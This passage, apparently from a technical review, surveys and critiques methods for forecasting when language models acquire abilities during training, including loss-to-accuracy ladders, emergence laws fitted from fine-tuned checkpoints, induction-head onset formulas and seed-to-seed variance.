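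They suggest that more than one circuit can solve such a task, and that one which improves faster with model size eventually takes over. If so, a curve fitted while the weaker circuit dominates is little help in predicting when the stronger one will take over. Their only evidence is that a two-circuit curve fits the scores better. The tests of PassUntil also compared finished models of different sizes. A developer using it on a single run would need compute for repeated sampling at every checkpoint.

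### Splitting the questions by difficulty

Multiple-choice tests need a different approach. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) argue that a flat average score can hide opposite trends. They tested 56 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and grouped the questions by how well models did on them before the average score jumped. As training compute increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, dipped and rose again, while performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose. These trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its second rise.

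One of the hard questions asks which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave a probability of 29% to an answer that would be right without the "not", and 18% to the correct one. A model that understands the topic a little better can do worse on such a question until it also learns to handle the negation.

Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses these opposing trends. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and scores each answer as $-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right option relative to the other options. It fits one polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the jump. It then averages the two extrapolated curves and converts the result to accuracy with a straight line, which is also fitted to the smaller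 models.

On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while an S-curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. On a set of arithmetic questions, the S-curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

However, the test was easier than a real forecast. Wu and Lo located the jump by eye on a plot that included the larger models, then used that location to decide which models counted as "below the jump". A forecaster waiting for the jump doesn't have that plot. Wu and Lo also chose the polynomial degrees, five for the easy questions and two for the hard ones, to suit the pattern they had already found. Polynomials tend to rise or fall steeply outside the range of the data. On MMLU the curve for easy questions came out too high and the one for hard questions too low, so the forecast relied on the two errors cancelling.

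A quadratic fitted to a score whose fall is levelling off will always turn upwards eventually, whether or not the model gains the ability. The method therefore needs testing on abilities that models never gain. It also needs testing on checkpoints from a single run, because Wu and Lo compared different models. They warn that some tasks where ability appears suddenly may not show this pattern.

### Following an easier test

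If the target score is flat, a forecaster can look for a related score that is already moving. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, tried this for tool use, the ability to call outside programs to complete a task. They measured it with T-Eval, a benchmark that is too hard for early checkpoints. They used the scores of 17 pairs of existing models to find which of 42 easier benchmarks ranked models most similarly to T-Eval.

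They also wanted benchmarks on which differences in score reflected more than luck. To find them, they trained three small models that differed only in their random choices and five that had different training text, and preferred benchmarks whose scores varied more with the text than with the random choices. They combined six benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and logical inference, into the proxy for tool use.

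The final test covered five models. Ranking them by the proxy scores of early checkpoints put one of the ten pairs in the wrong order, while ranking them by training loss put four in the wrong order. This is thin evidence, because a random ordering of five models gets at most one pair wrong about 4% of the time, and the result was the best of three versions of the method. The other two got two and four pairs wrong. More importantly for forecasting an onset, a ranking doesn't predict when a model will cross the threshold. The developer would still have to know which proxy score corresponds to the threshold on T-Eval and when the model will reach that score.

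Patel and colleagues apply the same idea at a much finer scale. They give the model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and compute 80 measures of how well it predicts each next token, all from one pass through the text. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, with more weight on common tokens. Another is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still be able to predict the tokens in an expert's solution, so these measures can change while its benchmark score is at chance.

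They chose a measure using only the early checkpoints, by fitting each candidate to the first half and keeping the one that best predicted the second half. The errors on the Olmo 3 run at step 1.4 million, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Predicted from steps | Predicted from general loss | Predicted from expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10.5 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 12.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
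| MMLU | 5.8 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 3.6 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Average of all ten | 5.5 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Expert solutions more than halved the average error, but they were not best on every benchmark, and the early scores gave no sign that OpenBookQA would be the one where the plain S-curve was almost exact. All ten results come from one run. To predict a date from the relation, a developer would also have to forecast the measure itself. This looks feasible. On six harder reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues fitted the measures up to step 350,000 and extrapolated to about four times as much training, with an average error of 3% of each measure's range. They did not extrapolate accuracy on those benchmarks, where a long flat stretch is more likely.

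### Forecasting the loss first

Since the loss falls smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate it and then convert the result to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two open OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on different amounts of text. This took about 1% of the compute that the two target models needed.

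The first step predicts the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark from the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The second converts that loss to accuracy with an S-curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{m}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the floor, $m$ the size of the climb, $k$ its steepness and $L_0$ the loss at its midpoint. The second fit used about 1,400 checkpoints from throughout the 16 runs, because checkpoints of different sizes and stages of training fell close to the same curve. The approach is therefore promising for a model still in training, since its checkpoints should lie on the curve too.

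On MMLU, the method predicted 48.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 49.0%, and 51.3% for the larger one, which scored 51.6%. Errors were about two points or less on three other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, and averaged 6.9 points on the remaining four. The method did worst on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, where it predicted 51.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.9%. The first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy for a given loss, so the errors added up.

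This success is only limited evidence that onsets can be predicted, for two reasons. First, small models can't supply the final height of the S-curve, so Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. Second, and more importantly, they predicted an easier version of each test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The score depends only on which answer text the model gives the highest probability, and small models already beat chance. In the more familiar version, the model reads all the options and picks a letter. Bhagia and colleagues say this ability does not emerge until a model has several billion parameters, so every model in the ladder would have scored at or near chance.

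Before the onset, accuracy stays at its floor even as the loss changes, so a forecaster who could predict the loss perfectly would still not know the loss at which accuracy starts to climb. The forecaster has to take that value from other models trained on the same text, as Du and colleagues' loss thresholds allow, or fine-tune the checkpoints so that accuracy starts to climb earlier, as Snell and colleagues do.

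The forecast error also depends on which loss is used. When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on general web text instead of on the correct answers, the error for the smaller target model fell from 16.9% of the true score to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, but rose from 1.3% to 2.2% on MMLU. Fitting accuracy directly to model size and data, without using the loss, gave larger errors on four of the eight benchmarks. The step from loss to accuracy tended to have the largest errors on benchmarks whose loss fluctuated most over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model, so these fluctuations are a useful warning sign.

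In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) predict accuracy without choosing an equation. They use TabPFN, a network trained on artificial tables to predict missing values, and give it a table of settings, training progress and scores from earlier runs. It predicted the average score on ten benchmarks for models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters from the records of smaller models, with an average error of 1.6 points. The error was 2.5 points when the table included only final scores, without scores from the middle of the earlier runs. The predictions for the 1-billion-parameter models were too low by 2.4 points on average, and most of those models scored higher than any model in the table. A forecast with this bias would put the threshold crossing too late.

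### The frozen forecast for the Marin run

Most of these tests are retrospective, so the forecaster could have adjusted the method after seeing the outcome. Li and Liu also forecast a run that was still in progress. Marin, an open project, was training a language model with about 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token, and publishing measurements as they came in. On August 25, 2026, Li and Liu saved a forecast of the model's loss on Paloma, a collection of held-out text from many sources.

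The forecast used 77 checkpoints from four smaller Marin runs and five from the large run, which had completed 3.84% of its training. For each checkpoint, TabPFN received the compute used, the progress through training and the number of active parameters. By September 24, 14 new measurements were available to compare with the forecast.

| Forecast | Average error in loss |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, smaller runs and the large run's first five checkpoints | 0.0216 |
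| Marin's own scaling law, smaller runs only | 0.0576 |
| TabPFN, smaller runs only | 0.0788 |

TabPFN did better than the project's law only when it had the large run's own early measurements, which the law didn't use. A fairer comparison would shift the law up or down to match the five early checkpoints.

In the invented run from the previous section, the loss reaches 2.2 after about 390 billion tokens. An error of 0.0216 in the forecast loss would make the predicted token count wrong by a factor of about 1.2, and an error of 0.0576 would make it wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The improvement would therefore be useful if it held up. But the method forecasts loss, not a benchmark score, so it can't predict the onset by itself.

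All 14 measurements fell inside TabPFN's 90% prediction intervals. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the intervals have the right width. If the measurements were independent, correct 90% intervals would contain all 14 about 23% of the time, and intervals that were too wide would do so more often. Successive checkpoints of one run tend to be off in the same direction, so the measurements are not independent. Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after the first two measurements had arrived, though they had already fixed the forecast.

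Li and Liu's forecast covered the whole run, but the public log marked the run as crashed on September 24. The last measurement, at 14.61% of training, was a loss of 2.25. They had forecast a loss of 2.03 at the end of training, with an interval from 1.85 to 2.46. The top of that interval is above 2.25, so the forecast allowed for the model getting worse over the remaining 85% of training.

Their retrospective tests also show that a run's own history provides little by itself, even for a quantity as smooth as the loss. They took seven large runs from another set of Marin experiments and forecast the rest of each loss curve from its first 20%. A power law fitted to that first part had an average error of 0.082. TabPFN had an error of 0.058 using only the records of 81 smaller runs, with no data from the run being forecast. With both sources of information, the error fell to 0.025, although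 only four of the seven forecasts improved.

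## Fine-tuning early checkpoints to see the onset sooner

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. A checkpoint that scores at chance when only prompted with a task can score well above chance after fine-tuning, so checkpoints can differ even while their prompted scores are flat. Snell and colleagues built a forecasting method on those differences. Unlike the curve fits in the previous section, it can be used before the prompted score starts rising.

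### How fine-tuning moves the onset

Snell and colleagues used checkpoints from the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama models. They tested each checkpoint with a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few solved examples before the question, and again after fine-tuning. As pretraining loss fell, both sets of scores stayed flat and then climbed. The fine-tuned scores began to climb at a higher loss, which means in weaker models. The shift was about the same for all three sizes.

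More fine-tuning data moved the onset further towards weaker models. The shift was large with the full training set and smaller with a few hundred examples. A forecaster can therefore measure the onset at several amounts of data and extrapolate to almost none, where the few-shot onset should be.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reports the same shift in a different set of models. Among models trained before November 2023, MMLU scores rose above chance at about $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining compute, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they rose above chance at about $6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Results on GSM8K were similar. This confirms that fine-tuning shifts the onset, but the paper does not use the shift to make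 forecasts.

### The emergence law

The method starts from the broken line in the second section, with floor $B$, slope $A$ and an onset at pretraining loss $E$. Snell and colleagues let the onset depend on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k\log(D)^{\alpha} + C$$

They call this an emergence law. With $k$ and $\alpha$ positive, more examples give a higher $E$, so the onset comes in a weaker model. They chose the form because it fitted, not because theory supported it, and it generally forecast better than a power law in $D$ itself.

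Nobody observes $E(D)$ directly, because each fine-tuning run gives only one score for one checkpoint. So they put this law into the broken line,

$$\text{Perf}(L, D) = A\max\left(k\log(D)^{\alpha} + C - L,\ 0\right) + B,$$

and fit all five parameters at once by minimising the squared errors. Runs with less data get more weight, since they are closest to the case of interest. An optional sixth parameter raises the floor for fine-tuned models, which can learn trivial things such as the commonest answer. It also lets the fit include the few-shot scores, whose only message is that the onset hasn't happened yet.

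The forecast is $E(D_0)$, where $D_0$ is the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt, for instance five on MMLU. This treats examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning examples, an assumption made more for convenience than on principle. However, doubling $D_0$ or setting it to 1, which makes the logarithm zero and the forecast $C$, barely changed the forecast's accuracy.

Collecting the data requires many fine-tuning runs. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned each of six checkpoints on the full fine-tuning dataset and on two random samples at each of six smaller sizes, for a total of 78 runs. The same scheme took 189 runs for CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical.

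### An invented example

Suppose the latest available checkpoint has a loss of 2.00 and still scores at chance with a five-example prompt. After fine-tuning on 6,400, 1,600 and 400 examples, the onsets appear at losses of about 2.57, 2.34 and 2.16. The law fits these with $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.80$, using natural logarithms. For a five-example prompt,

$$E(5) = 0.01 \times (\ln 5)^2 + 1.80 \approx 1.83,$$

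so the forecast is that the few-shot score will start to climb when the loss reaches 1.83.

Other values of $\alpha$ fit almost as well. The next table shows three curves, with $k$ and $C$ adjusted so that they all agree at 400 and 6,400 examples.

| Examples | Onset if α = 1 | Onset if α = 2 | Onset if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 1,600 | 2.36 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| 400 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
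| 100 | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.05 |
| 5 (the prompt) | 1.51 | 1.83 | 1.97 |

At 1,600 examples, the curves differ by at most 0.04 nats, which noise could easily hide, yet their forecasts differ by almost half a nat. Runs with 100 examples would separate the curves better, but the onset would then fall around the latest checkpoint's loss of 2.00, leaving hardly any climb to see. The most informative runs are therefore the ones with the least data that still show an onset.

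To get an interval, Snell and colleagues used a program that draws 100,000 sets of parameters, favoring sets that fit the scores well. They treated all parameter values as equally likely before taking the scores into account. Each set gives its own $E(D_0)$, and the middle 90% of these onsets form the interval. If the draws in the invented example ranged over all three columns of the table, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.0.

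A setting called the temperature controls how much a bad fit counts against a set of parameters, and also how wide the interval is. The sampler was extremely unstable until they tuned the temperature. They tried seven values and kept the largest for which the most frequently drawn onset matched the onset from the best fit. This is a sensible way to stabilize the sampler, but it doesn't ensure that a 90% interval contains the onset nine times in ten.

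### The test on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, whose few-shot scores had not visibly started to climb on any of the four benchmarks. The scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did climb, so they located the actual onset by fitting a broken line to the few-shot scores of all three sizes. They counted a forecast as a success if it came within 0.1 nats of this onset.

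| Benchmark | Forecast onset (loss) | Actual onset | 90% interval | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9 times |

All four forecasts succeeded, with errors from 0.003 to 0.064 nats. The lead was measured separately, by removing the latest checkpoints and refitting the law. It is the compute used to train the first checkpoint past the onset, divided by the compute used to train the most trained checkpoint in the earliest successful fit. Within one run, a lead of 4.3 times would mean a forecast made less than a quarter of the way to the onset. But the test extrapolated from a small model to larger ones, relying on loss to connect them, rather than following a single run to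 its onset.

The method also correctly forecast that the second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. On the shared web pages, the forecast onset losses were 2.254 for the first series and 2.311 for the second, and the actual losses were 2.226 and 2.318. A developer could have used the small models alone to tell which training text would bring the onset sooner.

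The 0.1-nat criterion is lenient. It is as large as the difference between the Llama 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. The four actual onsets all lie between 1.81 and 1.99, so a constant forecast of 1.90 would have passed on every benchmark. The law does add something, because nobody could have picked 1.90 in advance and that forecast's average error would have been more than twice the law's, but the four successes are less impressive than they sound.

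The forecasts also depended heavily on which data went into the fit. Snell and colleagues refitted the law 18 ways on each benchmark, mostly with fewer checkpoints or less fine-tuning data. About a third of the resulting forecasts missed by more than 0.1 nats, many of them by far more. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the latest checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985. They had also drawn two random samples at each data size, and the error was 1.557 using only the first samples and 0.035 using only the second. A forecaster who happened to draw samples like the first would not yet have had an actual onset to check the forecast against.

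The GSM8K fit included the three checkpoints that were already past the onset. That was fair, since a forecaster at the time could not have known they were, but the fit may have relied on a climb that had already begun. Without the three latest checkpoints, the error was 0.110, just outside the criterion. The lead of 3.9 times comes from removing the four latest, which gave an error of 0.044, even though the forecast with one more checkpoint had failed.

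Only two of the four 90% intervals contained the actual onset. The GSM8K interval did, but it excluded the law's best estimate of 2.006. Intervals made by refitting the law to resampled data missed the same two onsets. Correct 90% intervals would contain two or fewer of four onsets about 5% of the time, so these intervals are probably too narrow. Even four hits would not have shown that the intervals were correct, because intervals that covered only 70% of onsets would contain all four about a quarter of the time.

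A larger gap is that Snell and colleagues knew beforehand that all four abilities appear in larger models, so they could compare designs by how well each one recovered onsets they had already measured. They never applied the law to a task that pretraining fails to teach, so their test doesn't measure how often the law predicts an onset that never comes.

### A forecast for harder programming problems

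Snell and colleagues also made one forecast without knowing the answer. On APPS, a hard programming benchmark, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models solved only 0.04% of problems on the first try, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. When they fine-tuned the three models on different amounts of APPS data, the onset again moved towards weaker models. The law predicted a few-shot onset at a loss of 1.361, with an interval from 1.324 to 1.386, which is below the largest model's loss of about 1.5.

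To turn this into a model size, they read the losses of four Llama 2 models off a published graph and fitted a curve to them. This gave the second section's estimate of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The resampling method gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion. Checking the forecast would require training a much larger model on the same text, which is proprietary.

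Neither range accounts for the size of error that counted as a success on the other benchmarks. On the same curve, an error of 0.1 nats would move the predicted onset to about 100 billion parameters in one direction or 1.2 trillion in the other. The fit also uses only three models, whereas the earlier tests had at least six checkpoints and some still failed when checkpoints were removed.

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extends the law to SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real faults in software projects. Fine-tuning raised the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B from 5% to as much as 44%, and the law accounted for 95% and 99% of the variation in their scores. Fitting fine-tuned scores is only the first half of the method, however. As the invented example showed, curves that fit equally well can predict very different few-shot onsets, and only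 a larger model's actual onset can show which prediction is more accurate.

### Why the onset moves

Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability that is already there. This matters for the forecast. If the ability is already there, the shifted onset and the few-shot onset both reflect the same progress. But if fine-tuning teaches the task, the shifted onset shows how easily a checkpoint learns it, which may have little to do with when pretraining will produce the ability.

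Their own experiments weakly suggest that fine-tuning brings out an existing ability. The MMLU onset did not move when they changed the number of solved examples in the prompt, or when they trained a short artificial prefix and left the model's parameters unchanged. But even the most restricted version of LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to a small, simple change in each weight matrix, moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning did. So moving the onset required changing the parameters, but only slightly.

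Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, restricted the change further by learning only one fixed vector per layer, which they added to the model's internal state for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. Since the added vectors are the same for every question, whatever distinguishes one question from another must happen in the original model. They conclude that the model already had the ability. But they studied finished models, most of which already did fairly well on these tasks, and the result may not hold for a checkpoint that scores at chance.

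On MMLU, fine-tuning seems to help partly by making models familiar with the multiple-choice format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned on questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the MMLU onset still came earlier. When they had models score the text of each answer instead of picking a letter, performance improved much more smoothly with compute, which suggests that a model can identify the right answer for some time before it can reliably pick the matching letter.

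Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning an early checkpoint teaches it the ability. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the internal arrangement of months, hours and numbers reached half its final strength by 21 billion tokens. The ability to step through them ("three months after March") took until 84 or 630 billion, depending on the subject. Fine-tuning a checkpoint from 9 billion tokens on 7,000 examples took 30 passes through the data to reach about 95% accuracy. After 10 passes, accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 99.9% when the training also pushed the model towards the right internal arrangement. If fine-tuning only brought out an existing ability, supplying the arrangement should not have helped so much.

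Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest an explanation between these two. They took a Pythia checkpoint from just before an onset and made 16 of its attention heads attend to the same tokens as in the next checkpoint. This brought out most of the ability, so the checkpoint already had everything else it needed. Fine-tuning might therefore work by teaching the few missing attention patterns, although they did not test this.

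The emergence law may fail on tasks that fine-tuning can teach and pretraining cannot. Gröger and colleagues used two such tasks, a letter cipher and a lookup table, whose arbitrary rules appear nowhere in the pretraining text. Fine-tuning on such a task might produce an orderly series of onsets, from which the law would forecast a few-shot onset that never comes. Fitting the law to a cipher task would test this with little compute.

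### Does pretraining loss predict fine-tuned performance?

The law describes a checkpoint by its pretraining loss alone, so two checkpoints with the same loss should respond alike to fine-tuning. This held across the three OpenLLaMA sizes, which shared their training text and most of their training setup.

Loss does not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning when the training setup varies. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, trained with different objectives and data. Choosing the version with the lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, identified the better one after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Other measures taken before fine-tuning reached about 70%. The result does not contradict Snell and colleagues, because these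 were different models rather than checkpoints from one run, but it does mean that an emergence law fitted to one training recipe can't be applied to another by matching the loss.

Loss can mislead within a single run too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo model to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. In smaller models, they found that longer pretraining made the parameters more sensitive to changes, so the same amount of fine-tuning did more damage.

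This decline is probably not a problem for the forecasts described here. It began after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model had seen about 330, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens. The decline would matter for a small model trained for a very long time, because later checkpoints could start to look less capable after fine-tuning just as the few-shot onset approached.

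A forecast loss is also hard to turn into a date, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each update) towards the end of a run. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run did consistently worse on general benchmarks and maths than models trained to completion on the same number of tokens. A forecaster who extends the loss curve from the middle of a run without allowing for the later drop in learning rate would tend to predict the onset too late.

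Testing a checkpoint on the task itself may be more informative than measuring its loss. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to test base models directly on tasks such as SWE-bench, and the models' ranking stayed the same after identical light fine-tuning. Other developers already fine-tune successive checkpoints briefly to follow their progress. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for maths and search, MMLU scores measured this way rose from 44% to 73% during a second stage of training on more specialised text, though scores on some benchmarks fell between checkpoints. The last checkpoint had slightly more fine-tuning than the others, but most of the rise probably came from the second stage. An emergence law fitted to the first stage would not have accounted for the change of text.

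## How much of the timing is set by the training setup and how much by chance

The forecasts so far relied mostly on measurements from the run itself. Before the run starts, a developer already knows the batch size, the context size, the training text and the size of the model. The more precisely these settings determine the onset, the less measurements from the run can improve a forecast. To be useful, any other forecast therefore has to be more accurate than a baseline based on the onsets of earlier runs with the same settings.

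### A law for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues found a formula for when induction heads form during training. They trained 29 models with 50 to 350 million parameters and also used six Pythia models with up to 7 billion. They gave each model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly its best head attended, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current token the first time. They then fitted a line with two bends to this score over training and took the first bend as the onset.

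They assumed that the number of updates before the onset, $U$, depends on a power of the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and a power of the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence). Taking logarithms makes this a straight-line relation,

$$\ln U = \alpha + \beta \ln B + \gamma \ln C,$$

which ordinary regression can fit. The result was

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Multiplying by the $B \times C$ tokens in each update gives the onset in tokens:

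$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

With double the batch size, the onset comes after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens, because both exponents in the first formula are less than 1. If both were 1, the onset would always come after the same number of tokens.

The Pythia models have a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so the law gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{13.0 \times 113} \approx 390 \text{ updates},$$

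or about 820 million tokens. In Howe's measurements of Pythia models, the same attention score was still only 0.019 at step 512 and had reached 0.93 by step 1,000. The climb therefore began at least 30% later than the law says, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit it.

The law can miss by that much even though its predictions correlate with the observed onsets at 0.986, because the number of tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Over so wide a range, the correlation can be very high while individual predictions are well off. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to four-fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in updates. Model size made no detectable difference.

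They also trained six of the settings with three seeds each. The published averages make sense only as base-10 logarithms, and converting them back gives the following.

| Batch size | Context size | Law (updates) | Average of three seeds | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 7% |
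| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 8% |

Three seeds are too few to measure a spread well, but the differences between seeds look small. In the fourth row they are far smaller than the law's error. So the training setup seems to determine most of the timing here, and the law captures only part of the setup's effect. For example, it has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained. A developer who can do one small run with the intended settings may learn more from its onset than from the law.

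The training text can also determine whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token repeated an earlier one, and how often the repeat was followed by the same token as before (the match rate). The fitted boundary for forming induction heads was a match rate of about 20% when half the tokens were repeats, and about 89% when only 1% were.

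The law predicts the same onset time for every run with the same settings, so it can't be used to predict which of Howe's thirty identical runs would reach its onset first. A forecast for an individual run has to explain this remaining variation in timing.

### When the seed decides

The spread is much larger for other abilities. Baherwani and colleagues tested the fifty Pythia runs, whose models have 14 to 410 million parameters, for four abilities: copying a string of digits, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The onset varied from seed to seed, and larger models got there earlier on average. All ten seeds succeeded on the digit task at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, while some smaller models never did. Even at about 124 million parameters, most seeds often could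 not identify the recipient.

"Never" here means not within 143,000 steps, so some of those runs might have succeeded later. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that some failures are permanent. They trained models of several sizes, using 200 random seeds per size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. Once the models had converged on the training task, they tested them on 40-digit numbers. None of the single-layer models succeeded. Some models with three or more layers did, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with model size.

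Their grammar experiment suggests why more training might not fix a failed run. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, "move the main verb's auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary". The two rules gave different results only on the test sentences. At some settings, most seeds scored near 100% and others near 0%, because they had learned different rules. Since the question examples in training fitted both rules, more training on those examples would do little to correct a model that had learned the wrong rule.

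Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they retrained a finished 500-million-parameter model 80 times, each time starting with new random values in its last attention layer and output layer. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the retraining text, some of the retrained models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored 25% or more. At 5%, most failed to learn the format. Above 20%, all of them learned it, and a model three times as large learned it reliably at 10%. These runs shared most of their starting parameters, so they may vary less than independent runs would.

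The overall training loss didn't split into two groups in the MMLU experiment. A new run could therefore fail even if its loss looked normal compared with that of earlier runs.

### A forecast from the settings alone

When seeds differ this much, a forecaster who knows the settings can predict only a distribution of onset steps and a probability of no onset. Suppose ten earlier runs had the same settings. Seven reached their onset, at steps 20,000, 28,000, 35,000, 41,000, 55,000, 70,000 and 98,000, and three were still at chance when training ended at step 143,000. The simplest forecast for an eleventh run is a 50% chance of an onset by step 55,000 and a 30% chance of none during the run. The average of the seven onsets, about step 50,000, would be a misleading forecast because it leaves out the three runs with no onset.

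The forecast also changes as the run goes on, even if the developer measures nothing except that the score is still at chance. At step 60,000, only five of the earlier runs remain comparable, and three of them never succeeded. The chance of failure has risen to 60%. In general, if a share $p$ of runs succeed and a share $F(t)$ of those have done so by step $t$, then

$$P(\text{never} \mid \text{not yet at } t) = \frac{1-p}{1 - p\,F(t)}.$$

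An internal signal is useful only if it improves on this. The invented example leaves plenty of room for improvement, but Howe's thirty runs leave much less, because even a constant forecast does fairly well on them.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the probability of failure. Three failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Baherwani and colleagues found ten successes in ten on the digit task at the two largest sizes, but a true failure rate of 26% would still produce that result about 5% of the time.

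A developer training a large model won't have ten earlier runs to forecast from. They could use smaller models instead, but if larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably, the forecast will place the ability too late in training and underestimate the chance that the model acquires it at all.

### The order of skills

Models may learn skills in much the same order even when they learn them at different points in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. The study tested it on 91 tasks, using published checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, the tasks were ranked by when accuracy first passed 80%. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

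Copying came first, then simple operations on letters and words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning were among the last. Tasks that chain two others, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals, usually came no earlier than their parts, with exceptions in 22 of 76 cases.

Models trained on different text do learn tasks in a similar order, but a rank correlation of 0.81 still means that roughly one pair of tasks in five appears in opposite orders in the two models. Tasks that a model never learned all share last place, so some of the correlation comes from both models failing to learn the same tasks. The correlation also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead defined the onset as a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5.

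The order in which models learn tokens is also similar across seeds. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five copies of a 124-million-parameter model with different seeds and tracked their predictions of a million individual tokens. The time at which a model learned each token correlated at 0.84 between runs. Later-learned and rarer tokens tended to vary more between runs.

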